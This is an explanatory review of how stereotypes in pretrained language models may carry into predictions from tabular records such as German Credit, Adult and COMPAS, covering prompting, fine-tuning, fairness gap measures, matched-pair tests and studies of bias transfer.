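# How bias in pretrained language models carries into decisions on credit, diagnosis and sentencing

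## How a language model makes predictions from records, and how unfairness is measured

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In text about people, some occupations appear more often next to "he" than "she", and some first names appear more often than others near words for poverty or crime. A model that predicts text well will have absorbed many such associations between demographic groups and traits, because they help it predict.

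Organisations that make decisions about people keep much of their information in tables, such as loan applications, patient records and criminal histories. Researchers have recently begun to write the rows of these tables out as text and have a language model predict the outcome, for example whether an applicant will repay a loan. An association the model learned from its training text can then affect who gets the loan. Researchers call this bias transfer. To study it, they need to know how the model turns a row into a prediction and what would count as an unfair prediction.

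### From table row to decision

German Credit is a dataset of bank loans from the 1970s, with one row per borrower. A language model takes only text as input, so each row must first be converted to a string, a step called serialization. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) simply writes each feature's name (the column label), a colon and the value. One applicant becomes "Age: 25 - 45", "Sex: male", "Job: skilled", "Housing: own", and so on through savings, checking account, a credit amount of 1345, a duration of 18 months and the purpose, "radio/TV". An instruction above the record asks for the credit risk of a German bank customer and allows two answers, "bad" or "good". The string ends with "Answer:".

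The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" gets 0.48, "bad" gets 0.32, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't valid answers. Dropping those and rescaling gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60 as the predicted probability that this man is a good risk. The bank then applies a cut-off to decide whether to lend, so he gets the loan if the cut-off is 0.5 but not if it is 0.65. The lender, not the model, sets the cut-off, but it affects every group's approval rate, so two studies of the same model can report different disparities just because they used different cut-offs.

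Longer answers need a correction. On another common dataset the two permitted answers are "greater than 50K" and "less than or equal to 50K", and the second would tend to lose simply because its probability is a product of more numbers below one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoostLLM*, follow earlier work in averaging over the tokens of each answer. For an answer c made of L tokens:

score(c) = (1/L) × the sum, over the tokens of c, of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of c)

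The probability of "good" is then exp(score(good)) divided by exp(score(good)) + exp(score(bad)), which for one-token answers gives back the 0.60 above.

Some commercial services do not expose these probabilities, so researchers parse the model's written answer or ask it to give a probability as a number. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, compared written answers with direct scoring of the labels. Without examples in the prompt, direct scoring was about 4.5 times faster, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost almost no accuracy, though the smallest model they tried lost a good deal. Scores are also useful for studying bias, because changing one word in the record may shift the probability of "good" from 0.60 to 0.55 without changing the written answer.

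### Prompting, frozen embeddings and fine-tuning

The loan example used prompting, which leaves the model's weights as they were after pretraining. Prompting is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no solved cases and few-shot when it contains some. In their few-shot runs, Liu and colleagues put 50 labelled records before the applicant's record. In a zero-shot run, the model's information about credit comes only from its earlier training and the wording of the instruction.

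Another approach uses the language model, without further training, only to turn each record into a list of numbers called an embedding. A separate, simple classifier then makes the prediction. Kang, Ram and colleagues' *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) uses a classifier that compares the new row's embedding with those of the labelled rows and takes a vote weighted towards the most similar ones. This worked poorly until they made two changes. They subtracted the average embedding from every embedding, because language-model embeddings lie in a narrow region and so all look similar. They also adjusted, for each task, how strongly the vote favours the most similar rows. The labels here come from the lender's own data, but pretraining still determines which applicants have similar embeddings. Two applicants who differ only in the sex column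 have different embeddings, so different labelled rows may count most in their predictions.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled records, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to make the correct answer more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has eight columns, B and A together hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million numbers in W. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, chose LoRA to save computing, and cite earlier evidence that it performs as well as full fine-tuning when a model of about this size learns to follow instructions. That evidence is about performance and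 doesn't show whether the two methods leave the same associations in place.

### Why use a language model on a table at all

The standard tool for making predictions from records is gradient-boosted trees. This method adds many small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. They are accurate and need little computing power, but they can't make predictions about credit until someone trains them on examples. A language model can make predictions without such examples, and it can also take in a free-text column, such as a job description or a clinical note, without anyone converting it to numbers first.

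Both advantages are real within limits. Grushina and colleagues found that on fairly simple tables, mid-sized language models with no examples came close to TabPFN-3 Plus with 16. TabPFN is a network pretrained on artificial tables instead of text, and it is a strong method for small datasets. On eight industrial datasets with free text, using the text columns alone, GPT-4o-mini with no examples reached a ROC-AUC of 0.687, while TabPFN-3 Plus and CatBoost, with 16 examples each, reached about 0.54. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. However, one of their scoring rules is generous. They replaced any value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, which is equivalent to reversing the ranking, and a user without labels could not know when to do this.

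The advantage disappears with more labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on nine tables, including German Credit, and compared it with XGBoost. The figures are average precision, which measures how well a method ranks positive cases above negative ones, up to a maximum of 100.

| Labelled examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
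| XGBoost | 57.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 60.0 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, boosted fine-tuning | 59.9 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 83.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning leads at four and eight examples and trails from 16 onwards. The method in the last row trains a series of small adapters, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, as boosted trees do. It also adds the decision paths of an XGBoost model to the prompt. It still matches XGBoost at 512 examples, but requires running both models. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also finds that boosted trees generally overtake language models as the number of labels grows, and that they cost much less to run.

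*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared LightGBM with three zero-shot language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using about 396,000 loans from the American platform LendingClub. LightGBM reached a ROC-AUC of 0.73, and the language models reached between 0.61 and 0.67. Averaging the best language model's predictions with LightGBM's gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

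Those were small models, but a much larger one has trouble too. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables in a single prompt, without tools. On eleven small datasets it averaged about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional method. They then blended the columns of 31 datasets at random, which varies the number of columns while keeping most of the information. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. It could still find and copy a designated column among 60, so the trouble lay in combining columns. Blended columns have no meaningful names, however, so this experiment tests learning from numbers alone, without the background knowledge that people hope to exploit. Garnelo and Czarnecki also deliberately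 excluded tools, with which the model could have written code to fit the boosted trees.

A bank with records of thousands of past loans has little reason to prefer a language model for its accuracy. The case for using one is strongest when labeled records are scarce, but that is also when there is the least evidence to correct the associations the model learned in pretraining.

### Adult, German Credit and COMPAS

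Most experiments on bias in tabular prediction use the same few datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) reports 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. The protected attribute (a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment) is usually sex.

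German Credit contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The task is to tell the 700 good loans from the 300 bad ones. Papers usually take sex as the protected attribute, but nobody can recover the borrower's sex from the file. The corrected edition, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains that single men and non-single women share one code.

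The COMPAS dataset covers defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were assessed in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk-scoring tool of the same name. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with re-arrest as an imperfect measure of reoffending. The protected attribute is usually race. The dataset's size depends on how it is cleaned. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) keeps 6,492 rows, 3,325 for Black defendants and 3,167 for white defendants.

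None of the three datasets represents a present-day decision well. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's income question contrived and advise scepticism about any broad real-world claim based on these datasets. The datasets have also been public for years, so a language model's training text may contain them. When Garnelo and Czarnecki hid every example of one class from the prompt, Claude still labelled the hidden rows of two classic datasets, iris and breast cancer, almost perfectly, which it could only have done from memory.

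### Intrinsic and downstream bias

Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model itself, apart from any task. A researcher might measure it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" after a sentence about a bank manager, or by checking whether the embeddings of women's names lie closer to words for family than to words for business. Downstream bias is a difference between groups in the model's predictions or error rates when it is used for a task, such as approving loans.

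Stereotypes in a model's representations and unequal decisions can each occur without the other. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, point out that fairness between groups in a table depends on how outcomes are distributed among those groups, which a test of the model's representations does not measure. A model free of stereotypes will still approve fewer women for loans if the women in the data have shorter credit histories and the model uses credit history. A model may also strongly associate women with nursing without this affecting its loan decisions.

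A downstream disparity is therefore weak evidence of bias transfer until someone compares it with the disparity from a method that has no pretraining on text. Liu and colleagues made this comparison on COMPAS. Zero-shot GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, predicted "did not reoffend" for 40% of African-American defendants and 82% of the others. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and learns only from the table, made that prediction for 50% and 77%. Much of the disparity therefore arises without any language model. Pretraining might explain the rest, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

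### Measuring a gap between groups

Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction (the loan is approved), Y = 1 for a favourable true outcome (the applicant would repay), and G for the group. Three measures recur:

- Demographic parity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = women)
- Equal opportunity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = women)
- Equalized odds gap: a combination of the equal opportunity gap with the false-positive gap, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = women)

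An invented lender shows how they work. It receives applications from 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Would default | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 55 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 36 |
| Approved, would default | 7 | 4 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. Among people who would repay, the model approves 48/60 = 0.80 of the men and 36/60 = 0.60 of the women, an equal opportunity gap of 0.20. Among those who would default, it approves 7/40 = 0.175 of the men and 4/40 = 0.10 of the women, a false-positive gap of 0.075. Some papers use the larger of these last two gaps as the equalized odds gap (0.20 here), and others use their average (0.1375). Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a disadvantage for women appears as a negative number. Cherepanova and colleagues divide the lower overall approval rate by the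 higher, which gives 0.73 here and 1 at parity.

Because equal shares of men and women would repay, the parity gap in this example comes entirely from unequal errors: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.15. When the groups differ in their true outcomes, a parity gap can arise without any errors. If only 40 of the women would repay, a model that made no mistakes would approve 60 men and 40 women, giving a parity gap of 0.20 and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Which gap matters is a moral and legal question, and the answer depends partly on why fewer women would repay.

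Small samples also make the measured gap less precise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the parity gap of 0.15 runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.29. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 rows, and a test set uses only some of them.

The lender could remove every gap by approving everyone. Each rate above would equal 1 for both groups, and the model would be right for the 60% who repay. Refusing everyone would also remove every gap. GPT-3.5 came close to approving everyone when Liu and colleagues tested it on German Credit with no examples. It called 98.0% of the women and 98.4% of the men good risks, a parity gap of 0.004. That is an excellent fairness result, but the model was useless for credit decisions, with an accuracy of 47% for women and 56% for men.

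A model can be highly accurate even if it gives everyone the same answer. Gorla and Puduppully tested Tabula-8B, a language model with extra training on about four million tables, and it was right 94.9% of the time on a stroke-prediction dataset. Predicting "no stroke" for every patient would be just as accurate. Across 64 tasks with two possible answers, the model's median gain in accuracy over always giving the most common answer was 2.5 percentage points. A small gap between groups should therefore be interpreted alongside the model's accuracy, the accuracy of a constant answer, and the approval rate in each group.

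### Matched pairs

All these gaps come from comparing different people. The men and women in a loan file differ in income, housing, job and much else, and a group gap includes the effects of all those differences. A matched-pair test holds those other factors fixed and doesn't require data on who repaid. The researcher takes one record, changes only a demographic signal such as "Sex: male" to "Sex: female", runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. If the applicant from the start had a 0.60 probability of being a good risk as a man and 0.55 as a woman, the difference for that pair is 0.05. Averaging the differences over many records gives the typical effect of the signal, and counting the pairs with different decisions shows how often the signal changes the result at a given cut-off.

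Either measurement can show a disparity when the other shows none. If a model approves only homeowners, in a town where 55 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women own their homes, the parity gap is 0.15, the same as in the table above. The matched-pair difference is zero, because changing the sex on an application never alters the decision. A model that marks down every application labelled female could still approve men and women at equal rates if the women in the sample had better savings, yet every matched pair would show a penalty. The results differ because a matched-pair test isolates the model's response to the signal the researcher changed, while a group gap measures the difference in outcomes for the people in the file, whatever caused it.

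Matched pairs have weaknesses too. Adult has a "relationship" column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", so changing only the sex can produce a woman listed as a "Husband", a record unlike any in the data. The average difference can also be near zero when the model penalizes some women and favors others. Matched pairs have a clear advantage on German Credit, where the column that records sex cannot be used to separate men from women. This makes any measured gap between the real men and women unreliable, but the matched-pair test still works because the researcher writes the sex into each record.

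## Does bias in the pretrained model predict bias in the adapted one?

A bank could test several language models for stereotypes and adapt the one with the best score for loan decisions. That would help only if intrinsic bias, measured before adaptation, predicts downstream bias, measured afterwards. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, called this idea the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into the task and cause harm there.

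If bias in the pretrained model carries into the adapted one, the groups or occupations with the strongest stereotypes before fine-tuning should show the largest disparities in the task. Weakening those stereotypes before fine-tuning should also shrink the disparities. Most studies check only for the correlation. Steed and colleagues also altered the pretrained model and checked whether the disparities changed.

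### Changing the model before fine-tuning

They used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks in a text using the words on both sides. It has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the models people now use for predictions.

One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The researchers measured downstream bias in each occupation by dividing the true-positive rate for people who use "she" by the rate for people who use "he". To measure intrinsic bias, they filled templates such as "[pronoun] is a [occupation]" and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave the two pronouns, after correcting for its overall tendency to favor one of them.

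The other task was to detect toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here downstream bias meant flagging harmless comments as toxic when they mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Intrinsic bias was measured by how negative RoBERTa's completions of short sentences about people from each group were, as scored by a second model.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered RoBERTa in three ways. They added random noise to its word embeddings, they replaced all its weights with random ones (which undoes pretraining altogether), and they applied a debiasing algorithm called SentDebias. The algorithm finds the directions in embedding space that carry the bias and subtracts them from each embedding h:

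new h = h − γ × (the part of h that lies along the bias directions)

Setting γ to 1 removes that part exactly, and the researchers tried values up to 50.

On the biographies, none of these changes to the pretrained model had much effect on the disparities. Across occupations, the ordinary model's disparities had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the model with no pretraining. The correlation was 0.96 with SentDebias at its strongest setting, although the intrinsic test showed the bias falling as intended. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography uses "he" as one whose biography uses "she".

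The toxicity results were less clear. Adding noise or removing pretraining modestly reduced the median disparity, but the largest disparities, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink. The model without pretraining was also a poor classifier, with 67% accuracy compared with 94% for the ordinary model, so its disparities are hard to compare with those of a working system.

### What the fine-tuning data explains, and what changing it could not fix

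In the unaltered model, intrinsic and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common source. Most nurses are women both in the web text used for pretraining and in the biographies used for fine-tuning, so RoBERTa could learn the association twice. They tested this with a regression, which for the biographies was:

log(true-positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies in the occupation + controls

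Without the share of "she" biographies, the regression on intrinsic bias explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias. It uses the score from each template separately, which is noisier than an average. Adding the share raised the explained variation to 50% and changed β₁, the coefficient on intrinsic bias, from 0.043 to −0.068. Among occupations with equal shares of women's biographies, a stronger association with women in the pretrained model therefore went with slightly worse recognition of women, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The 140 data points are 28 occupations measured with five templates each, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 140 independent points.

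For toxic comments, the pretrained association still had some predictive value after the researchers accounted for the fine-tuning data, and its coefficient barely changed. Across all pretrained versions of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7% rise in the false-positive measure. A ten-point rise in the share of the group's mentions in the fine-tuning data that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise. The fine-tuning data mattered more on both tasks.

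Correcting the fine-tuning data did not always remove the disparities, which suggests that the data were not their only source. When the researchers dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the remaining disparities still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. In the toxicity data, they removed every mention of the identity terms. A model with random starting weights then lost its original pattern of bias (the correlation fell to 0.09), because it had no other source for the association. The pretrained model kept its pattern, with a correlation of 0.93, and classified the single word "gay" as toxic.

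Steed and colleagues suspect that the pretrained embeddings supplied information that the fine-tuning data no longer contained. Pretraining therefore had its clearest effect where the fine-tuning data contained no information about a group, as can happen when labelled records are scarce.

### Other tests of fine-tuned models

An earlier study had already cast doubt on the link. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, worked with static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test. For each word w, the test computes

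s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

and then compares the scores of, say, career words with those of family words. The researchers made many versions of each embedding, some with less bias than the original and some with more, and trained a task model on every version. One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The other was detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

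Bias in the pretrained embeddings had no consistent relationship with bias in the adapted model across the experiments. In coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the model used word2vec embeddings but none when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, embedding bias correlated positively with the gap in recall (the share of hate speech the model catches) when the bias was altered by adjusting the finished embeddings, but negatively when it was altered by rebalancing the training text.

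Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, extended the question to 19 newer models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored each model on each test by the variance of its results across groups, then checked whether models with high intrinsic scores also had high downstream scores. The correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. Those for stereotypes ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

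Two studies of fine-tuned models reached the opposite conclusion. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa in two stages. They first trained it to detect hate speech on the social network Gab, with a penalty for relying on words such as "muslim". They then trained it on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, without the penalty. The resulting model correctly classified 81% of harmless newspaper sentences mentioning minority groups, compared with 73% for a model trained only on Stormfront. However, a model trained in both stages without the penalty reached 77%, so about half of the gain came from the extra training. The 73% figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

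The method failed in some cases. On coreference, the debiased model had a larger gender gap than a model that skipped the first stage, and treating several biases at once gave unstable results. The successes are compatible with the findings of Steed and colleagues, as they point out themselves. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model on a closely related task, rather than editing stereotypes out of the embeddings, and what the model learned partly survived a second round of training.

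Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found a much closer link in summarization. They replaced the subject's name in Wikipedia biographies with a name from another country and changed nothing else. When the French sprinter Antoine Richard became "Naoki Tsukahara", a fine-tuned BART model wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text said he was from France. BART made this kind of error in 27% of summaries with Asian names, 13% with European names, 4% with African names and 3% with names from the Americas.

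To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers had the pretrained model complete "[Name] is a citizen of" and counted how often it gave the name's country of origin. Across countries, the rank correlation between this score and the error rate was 0.80. Training only small added modules, instead of all the weights, cut the error rate for Asian names from 27% to 13%. Fine-tuning on other news datasets also produced fewer errors, but the correlations were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. After these changes, much the same nationalities still had the highest error rates.

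### Bias after prompting

All these studies adapted the model by training it further. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked whether bias carries over more reliably when the model is adapted by prompting alone. They tested four generative models, which predict the next word from the words before it: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

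Their main dataset was WinoBias, 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half, it could refer to either person, as in "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was."

Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure of bias for the pretrained model and the task, whereas earlier studies had used a different one for each. Their measure, selection bias, is the rate at which the model picks an occupation when the sentence has a male pronoun, minus the rate when it has a female one. A score of 30 percentage points for "carpenter" means the model picks the carpenter that much more often for "he" than for "she". They measured it first by having the model continue a text, which they count as intrinsic bias, and then by giving it a multiple-choice question with "Unknown" among the options.

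Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. The table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, in percentage points.

| Model | Intrinsic | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, ambiguous sentences | Zero-shot, unambiguous sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 7.3 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
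| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 45.4 | 11.0 | 0.97 |

The table omits Mistral because its published zero-shot figures match Llama 3 8B's to two decimal places in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Bias was several times larger on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones. A model that always follows the grammar has no selection bias on unambiguous sentences, and Llama 3 8B got about 95% of those right. The correct answer for an ambiguous sentence is "Unknown", and a model that picks someone instead has little besides the stereotype to base its choice on.

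The four models had also been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The researchers compared two of them, Mistral and Falcon, with their untuned versions. Average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. The scores before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon, so the pattern across occupations barely changed.

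For characteristics other than gender, the researchers used BBQ-lite, a set of questions about people from different social groups, and a different bias score. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. These figures need some caution because the paper includes only categories with statistically significant results, which removes the weakest ones. Age also has just two groups, "old" and "non-old", each measured over five runs, so a correlation near 1 means little more than that the same group did worse both times. Nationality has more groups, so its lower figure may be better evidence of how well a pattern survives.

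### How the size can halve while the correlation stays near 1

These correlations don't measure the share of the bias that survives, as an invented example with four occupations shows. In the example, positive scores indicate a lean toward men and negative scores a lean toward women.

| Occupation | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 60 | 32 |
| Guard | 40 | 18 |
| Cashier | −20 | −12 |
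| Nurse | −60 | −28 |
| Average size | 45 | 22.5 |

The average bias has halved, but the correlation between the columns is above 0.99. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on how widely each set is spread, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Adding 30 to every score in the first column would turn the cashier's bias from female to male, but the correlation with the original scores would be exactly 1.

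Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points with prompting, but the correlation was still 0.94.

In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told the same four models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. These instructions were deliberate attempts to change zero-shot bias, but they had little effect on its correlation with intrinsic bias. In Llama 3 8B, average zero-shot bias was 25.8 points with the first instruction and 32.8 with the second, while the correlation was 0.96 and 0.97. Across all four models, the correlation never fell below 0.92.

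For a lender, the size of the disparity determines how many people are denied a loan because of it, but the correlation can help the lender choose which groups to check first.

### Why the studies disagree

Sivakumar and colleagues stress that most earlier work studied masked models and fine-tuning, while theirs studied generative models and prompting. Both differences probably matter, but neither is enough to explain the conflicting results. Cao and colleagues included generative models and still found weak correlations, and Ladhak and colleagues found strong ones after fine-tuning.

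A high correlation is easier to get with prompting than with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and adds new data about the groups, so the original pattern can be lost in more ways. In the prompting experiments, the same network answers a question about the same sentence in two formats. A correlation of 0.98 there shows that the model is consistent, which is a weaker result than showing that an association survives further training. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning is more informative because the weights did change, although instruction tuning data contains far less about any one decision than a file of labelled loans would.

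Mismatched measures also explain part of the disagreement. If the intrinsic test measures whether a model associates women with unpleasant words, there is no strong reason to expect it to predict how often the model writes toxic text about women. Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one intrinsic test with non-toxic and toxic ones. For gender, the test's correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Other changes helped less. Restricting a stereotype comparison to the racial groups that both tests covered raised the correlation only from −0.08 to 0.19, still indistinguishable from zero.

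The choice of test sentences matters too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The measure explained 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias when it was computed on a different dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists drawn from the downstream tests. The correlations were now moderate to high for coreference, but still low or absent for hate speech.

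There is a further difference that gets less attention. The studies calculate their correlations over different things.

| Study | Adaptation | Each data point is | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Task model trained on fixed embeddings | An altered version of an embedding | No consistent sign |
| Cao and colleagues | Mostly fine-tuning | A model | −0.58 to 0.73 |
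| Steed and colleagues | Fine-tuning | An occupation or identity term | 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Ladhak and colleagues | Fine-tuning | A country | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues (gender) | Prompting | An occupation | At least 0.94 |

The higher figures come from comparing groups or occupations within one model, while the weak and inconsistent ones come from comparing different models or versions of a model. Both can occur in the same data, as the WinoBias results show. Llama 3 8B has clearly more intrinsic bias than Falcon 40B (36.9 points against 29.5) but slightly less after prompting (27.8 against 28.2), even though the correlation across occupations is at least 0.97 within each model. A bank that picks the model with the lowest stereotype score is relying on the comparison between models, where the evidence is weakest.

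### Correlation, cause and structured decisions

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the pretrained association causes the downstream one, and Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim. The occupational biases they measured closely follow the actual shares of men and women in US occupations, which any model trained on text about the real world is likely to pick up. Steed and colleagues found that a model with no pretraining, and so no inherited bias, showed much the same disparities across occupations because it had learned from the same biographies.

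Changing the bias in a pretrained model and then measuring bias in the adapted one gives better evidence of cause. Steed and colleagues did this by editing embeddings, and more recent work does it by making a model unlearn an association. Researchers can also plant a known bias before fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) did this with image models and found that the bias persisted after fine-tuning.

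Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks about text. In a coreference test, the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to, so a stereotype about occupations bears directly on the answer. The name-and-nationality errors are similar, because the task lets the model state the same association that the intrinsic test measured. In a loan decision, the model predicts whether someone will repay, and the record supplies evidence besides the stereotype. The unambiguous sentences also supply such evidence, but the evidence about repayment is never conclusive.

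The experiment closest to such decisions found hardly any transfer of bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the upper class. In the association test, each model was given only a surname and had to divide 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 assigned 54 more. The smallest difference was 6 points, for GPT-5.4 Nano.

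The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four pieces of relevant evidence, and matched versions differed only in the name. In five of the eight models, including Gemini and Claude, the effect of an elite surname fell within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations that the study had set in advance. The estimates for two others were too imprecise to judge. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite names a slight advantage, close to the edge of the margin. Removing the explicit weights for the four pieces of evidence did not produce a reliable advantage for elite names either.

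Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be clearly negative or strongly positive. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, which leaves almost no variation for an association score to predict. These near-zero effects are the stronger finding, because they show that a model can strongly associate a name with a stereotype and barely use it when scoring a person, at least when the profile is complete and the evidence is easy to score. Real credit files and criminal records are often incomplete and hard to score.

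## What fine-tuning overwrites and what it leaves

The experiment with Chilean surnames used prompting, so the models' weights did not change. A lender can instead fine-tune a model on its records of past loans, which changes the weights that hold the associations from pretraining. The records may contradict those associations, support them or contain no evidence about them.

### How labelled examples change an association

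Consider a very simple model with one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. After each labelled example, training adjusts every weight:

change in weight = step size × (true outcome − predicted probability) × value of the feature

Suppose one feature equals 1 for women and 0 for men, and pretraining has left a negative weight on it. The model gives a woman a 0.55 probability of repaying, and she repays, so the error is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.045, which shrinks the penalty for women. If women in the fine-tuning data repay only as often as the model predicts, the errors cancel out and the penalty stays. If every borrower in the data is a man, the feature is always 0 and its weight never changes, however many loans the data contains.

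*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* uses the same kind of model to explain why biases can survive fine-tuning. In that model, training changes the weights only in directions that the training examples contain, so a small dataset leaves many directions, and any bias along them, unchanged. A language model is far more complicated, because its features overlap and training on one group can change its predictions for another. Even so, a dataset with no evidence about an association is likely to have a different effect from one that contradicts it.

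When the data do contain evidence, a weighted average gives a rough picture of the competition. Suppose the pretrained model has a gap of 0.20 between men's and women's approval rates, a model trained on the loan data alone would have a gap of 0.05, and pretraining counts for as much as 100 labelled examples. After training on n examples:

gap = (100 × 0.20 + n × 0.05) / (100 + n)

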